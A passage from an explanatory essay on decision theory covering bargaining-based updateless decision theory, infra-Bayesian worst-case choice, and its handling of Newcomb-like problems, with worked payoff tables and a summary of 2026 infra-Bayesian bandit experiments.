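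The result also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side would have if they failed to agree. In a toy example from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the agent starts with 500 and Omega will ask it to pay five times over a single coin toss. Each payment costs 100 if the coin landed tails and earns 10,000 if it landed heads. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, it pays twice, for a product of 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000. Three payments give 6,100,000 and one gives 4,200,000. This calculation assumes a disagreement point of zero for both the heads and tails sides. If each side would keep its 500, as under the updating policy in Geometric UDT, any payment makes the tails side worse off, so the agent never pays.

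Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that there is no obvious answer to what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. They consider several disagreement points, including the worst available result for each theory and a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected moral value. Demski's choice of the updating policy as the disagreement point is easier to justify, because it ensures that no hypothesis does worse because the agent is updateless. But when heads and tails are separate parties to the bargain, it also preserves the updating agent's refusal to pay Omega.

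### Directly opposed hypotheses

Demski acknowledges a more serious difficulty, which arises if the AI also considers two hypotheses with exactly opposite utilities, that people want as many statues as possible and that they want as few as possible. Any gain for one of these hypotheses is a loss for the other, so an acceptable policy must leave both with a gain of zero. The product is then zero for every acceptable policy, so Geometric UDT is indifferent between updating and a trade that benefits the rainbow and puppy hypotheses without affecting the number of statues. Exponents do not help, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A natural repair would be to omit from the product any hypothesis that cannot gain, while still requiring that it not lose.

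This repair achieves nothing if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common when an AI gets its hypotheses from machine learning. Then no policy can be better for one hypothesis without being worse for another, so every policy is Pareto-optimal, just as every policy is admissible when each has an environment that favours it. Demski suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values. But choosing the coalition would mean judging which hypotheses are plausible enough to count, and that would require something much like a prior.

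## Worst-case guarantees in place of a prior

An agent that cannot justify any particular weights for its hypotheses could stop averaging over them and prepare for the worst one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel take this approach in *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making. Kosoy explains the basic rule in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent holds a convex set C of probability distributions, a *credal set*, and chooses the policy π that maximises

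min over μ in C of E_μ[u | π],

as if an adversary picked the distribution after seeing the policy. If the true distribution is anywhere in C, the agent's expected utility is at least this minimum.

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which the even bits follow a simple pattern, but none of its hypotheses describes the odd bits. Kosoy points out that a Bayesian who guesses a distribution for the odd bits may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even bits and leave the odd bits open. Predictors create the same difficulty, because an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating it.

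The agent may still need a prior. If it has several credal sets C₁, C₂, … as rival hypotheses, it can give them ordinary weights wᵢ and maximise the weighted sum of their worst-case values. A hypothesis under which every policy has the same worst case has no effect on the choice. But a hypothesis under which every policy except one has a bad worst case can determine the choice if its weight is large enough, much as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors do.

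### Updating without abandoning the plan

Planning ahead and updating can conflict for an agent with a single prior when a predictor is present, and for a worst-case agent even without one. Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and a worst-case agent considers two environments possible but has no probabilities for them. On tails it gets 6 in the first environment and 2 in the second, whatever it does. On heads it must choose between acts X and Y.

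| Act on heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, judged after heads | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Y, judged after heads | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| X, judged before the toss | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Y, judged before the toss | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers Y. If it sees heads, updates each distribution in the usual way, and applies the rule again, it prefers X.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this reversal by keeping some information that Bayesian updating discards. The agent replaces each distribution μ with an *affine measure* (λμ, b), which gives a payoff function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event, it keeps only the part of λμ consistent with the event, without scaling it back up, and adds to b the expected payoff from the branches that did not occur. In the example, b becomes 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and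 the payoffs on heads still count for half. X is therefore worth 5 + 3 and 0.5 + 1, as it was before the toss, and the agent still chooses Y. An agent that updates this way never departs from the plan it made at the start. Kosoy tells Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form.

### Turning a predictor into a set of environments

The distributions in a credal set can come from environments that respond only to what the agent actually does. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* represents a perfect predictor as a set of such environments, one for each policy the predictor might predict, with that prediction fixed. If the agent acts contrary to the prediction, the model treats the result as a logical contradiction and drops that branch's probability. Losses in the post range from 0 to 1, so a missing branch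 adds no loss, which is equivalent to the best possible reward. The adversary wants the agent to do badly, so it avoids predictions that the agent would refute and picks the correct one.

| Policy in Newcomb's problem | Prediction fixed at one-boxing | Prediction fixed at two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | R | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box | R | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent one-boxes for any R of at least 1,000,000. Two-boxing dominates in the table that lists only the contents of the opaque box. The two tables differ only in the two entries marked R, where the predictor is wrong. A causal theorist would object to replacing those two entries, even if she is sure that the prediction is correct.

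The encoding also depends on the worst-case rule. Suppose R is 10,000,000 and an agent instead maximizes its average reward, giving the first environment a weight of 90%. One-boxing then averages 1,900,000 and two-boxing averages 9,000,100, so the agent two-boxes to get R, a reward that exists only in the model.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent can refute a prediction only if the coin lands tails. In the table, R is 10,000, the highest payoff in the problem.

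| Policy | Prediction fixed at paying | Prediction fixed at refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4,950 | 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays, but only because the coin is fair in both environments. If the adversary could also choose how the coin lands, it would choose tails. Paying would then be worth −100 at worst and refusing 0, so the agent would refuse. If the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 10% and 90%, paying is worth at least 910, so it still pays. Under the worst-case rule, as under dominance, the answer therefore depends on whether the coin is a known chance.

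CDT gives the wrong answer by the ex ante standard in these two problems, and EDT does in XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner 1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner writes a letter demanding 1,000. He sends it exactly when there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse. EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But a policy of paying costs 10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs 10,000. The worst-case costs in the encoded problem are these same two figures, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

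### Predictions the agent cannot refute

The encoding fails for transparent Newcomb when a perfect predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

| On a full box | On an empty box | Payoff with the real predictor | Worst case in the encoded problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1,000 | 1,000 |
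| Two-box | One-box | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent would one-box if it saw a full box and two-box if it saw an empty one. The adversary can pick the environment that predicts two-boxing in both situations. The box is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The prediction about a full box is false, but the agent can't refute it because it never sees a full box.

The agent is therefore indifferent between a policy that is actually worth 1,000,000 and one that is worth 1,000. Dominance doesn't help it choose the better one. If R is 1,000,000, the two policies get the same payoff in every encoded environment. If R is higher, always two-boxing dominates, because it also earns R in environments where the fixed prediction is that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box.

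The version that depends on the empty box does not have this problem. A false prediction of two-boxing leaves the box empty, and in that situation the agent can refute the prediction by one-boxing.

A small chance of refutation may not be enough either. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time when it expects two-boxing on a full box, and R is 1,001,000. In a single round, the adversary can still use the false prediction against an agent that would one-box on a full box. The agent's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, the same as if it always two-boxed. A larger R would deter the adversary, but no R is large enough if the agent has no chance of refuting the false prediction.

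Repetition also improves the agent's worst case. In the post's model, a single refutation gives the agent the best score for the whole run. If the chance of refutation is 1% per round, an adversary that always makes the false prediction has a 37% chance of avoiding refutation for 100 rounds and a 0.004% chance for 1,000. Over enough rounds, the adversary does better by predicting correctly most of the time, and the agent's worst-case average approaches 1,000,000 per round.

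The post's theorem shows that this works for problems that satisfy *pseudocausality*. An outcome *agrees* with a policy if every action in it is the one the policy would take after the same observations. A problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π\* such that any policy whose possible outcomes all agree with π\* is also optimal. If the agent faces such a problem repeatedly and discounts later rounds by a factor γ, the lowest worst-case loss in the encoded problem approaches the lowest expected loss in the original as γ approaches 1. In this limit, any family of policies, one for each γ, that is optimal for the encoded problem is also optimal for the original.

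The first half of the proof is that the encoded problem is never easier than the original, because the adversary can always predict correctly. For the second half, suppose the agent follows π\* in every round. Pseudocausality ensures that any false prediction that would make the agent do worse than the optimum has at least some fixed chance of being refuted. The adversary can make such predictions in only a limited number of rounds before refutation becomes almost certain, and those rounds count for less and less as γ approaches 1.

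Transparent Newcomb with the perfect full-box predictor violates the condition. An agent that always two-boxes always finds the second box empty and takes both. The optimal policy of one-boxing only on a full box would do the same when the box is empty, but always two-boxing is not optimal. (The other optimal policy, always one-boxing, fails the test in a similar way.) If the predictor sometimes errs, the agent that always two-boxes will sometimes take both boxes when the second is full, which the optimal policy would not do, so the condition holds.

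In repeated Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include an encoding of the problem must converge to one-boxing to have low regret. The learners that Bell and colleagues studied converge to two-boxing. But the infra-Bayesian learner needs the right hypothesis from the start.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented a working agent for small problems in which the situation never changes. The agent stores a finite list of affine measures and a grid of candidate policies, some of them randomised. In each round it finds the policy with the highest worst-case value and samples an action from it. The main baselines are Bayesian agents that choose greedily or by Thompson sampling. As a check, the researchers gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single affine measure containing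 the same prior as a Bayesian agent, and the two behaved identically in four bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two "arms" with unknown chances of a reward.

In another bandit problem, the chance of a reward can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It can fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that picks the first arm can fall short by 0.5. Each Bayesian baseline was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of these priors favour the first arm. An agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm, as the paper acknowledges, so the result is not strong evidence against Bayesian agents in general.

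The agent would stay with the second arm even if the first kept doing better. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) treats such problems as a game in which an adversary chooses the distribution of outcomes after the agent picks an arm, and measures regret against the value of that game. If the chances were always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would have no regret in this sense, even though it would give up 0.3 per round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) uses the same kind of benchmark and describes it as easier to compete with than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

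A third experiment measured how much reward this caution gives up. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
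| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the damage a badly wrong prior can do, but in mostly safe worlds its regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with an accurate prior.

The Newcomb experiment has smaller prizes. The transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. An agent that one-boxes with probability p faces a predictor of accuracy α, which predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent gets 10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, plus 1 whenever it two-boxes, so its expected reward is

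10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls if it is below, so the agent should always one-box above that accuracy and always two-box below it. The simulated agent did so. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. The threshold follows from the usual condition that one-boxing must raise the chance of a full box by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, here 2α − 1 > 1/10. With prizes of 1,000,000 and 1,000, the switch would come at an accuracy of 0.5005.

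The agent knew the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no need to guard against a worst case. The program also calculated each policy's value directly instead of using fixed predictions and an unbeatable reward. The result therefore confirms that an agent which compares whole policies will one-box when it should, as any ex ante optimiser would. It doesn't show whether an infra-Bayesian agent could discover the predictor from experience.

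### Worst-case choice and dominance

A worst-case optimal policy can be dominated. The inspector's best worst case is 0, which she gets by scrapping every part. Suppose she can also sell scrapped parts for their metal, and a sound part fetches 1 and a faulty part 0. Scrapping without selling is worth 0 whether the part is sound or faulty, so scrapping and selling dominates it, yet both policies have a worst case of 0, the highest available. In the finite classical setting, an agent can avoid this problem by choosing an admissible policy among the worst-case optimal ones. At least one exists, because any policy that dominates a worst-case optimal policy has a worst case at least as good.

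Worst-case choice in that setting is also a special case of Bayes-optimality. *Minimax Procedures* (Kempthorne, 2016) presents John von Neumann's theorem as a game between a statistician and Nature. If the sets of states and policies are finite and both players can randomise, it makes no difference who commits first. Nature then has a *least favourable* prior, meaning a prior under which the statistician's best expected utility is lowest, and the worst-case optimal policy is Bayes-optimal for it. In the inspector's original problem, any prior on which at most 20% of parts are sound is least favourable. Once she can sell the metal, the only least favourable prior is certainty that every part is faulty. Scrapping without selling is dominated, but it is still Bayes-optimal for that prior, which gives no weight to the state where selling helps.

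Conversely, the University of Washington's *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves that a policy is worst-case optimal if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior and has the same expected payoff in every state. Always scrapping passes this test in the original problem, because it is worth 0 whether the part is sound or faulty.

The link to a prior requires expected payoff to be linear in the agent's randomisation probabilities, which can fail with copies and predictors. For the two copies that each choose A with probability p, the highest worst-case expected payoff is 1/4, at p = 1/2. But if Nature must commit to a prior first, the agent can expect at least 1/2 by always choosing A or always choosing B, whichever suits the more probable state. The order of commitment therefore matters, and the worst-case rule selects a policy that is admissible but optimal for no prior.

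Affine measures extend this to every admissible policy. Suppose an admissible policy has payoffs s₁, …, sₙ in n states. Add an offset bᵢ = K − sᵢ to all payoffs in state i, where K is large enough that no offset is negative. The policy now gets K in every state. Any policy with different payoffs does worse in at least one state, since otherwise it would dominate the admissible policy. Its worst case is therefore below K, so the admissible policy is worst-case optimal with these offsets.

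The argument doesn't use convexity, so it also covers the two copies' policies that have no matching prior. For p = 1/4, the payoffs are 0.0625 and 0.5625, and an offset of 0.5 in the first state makes them equal. But we calculated the offsets from the policy we wanted to justify. A different admissible policy would give different offsets, and the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer one set to another.
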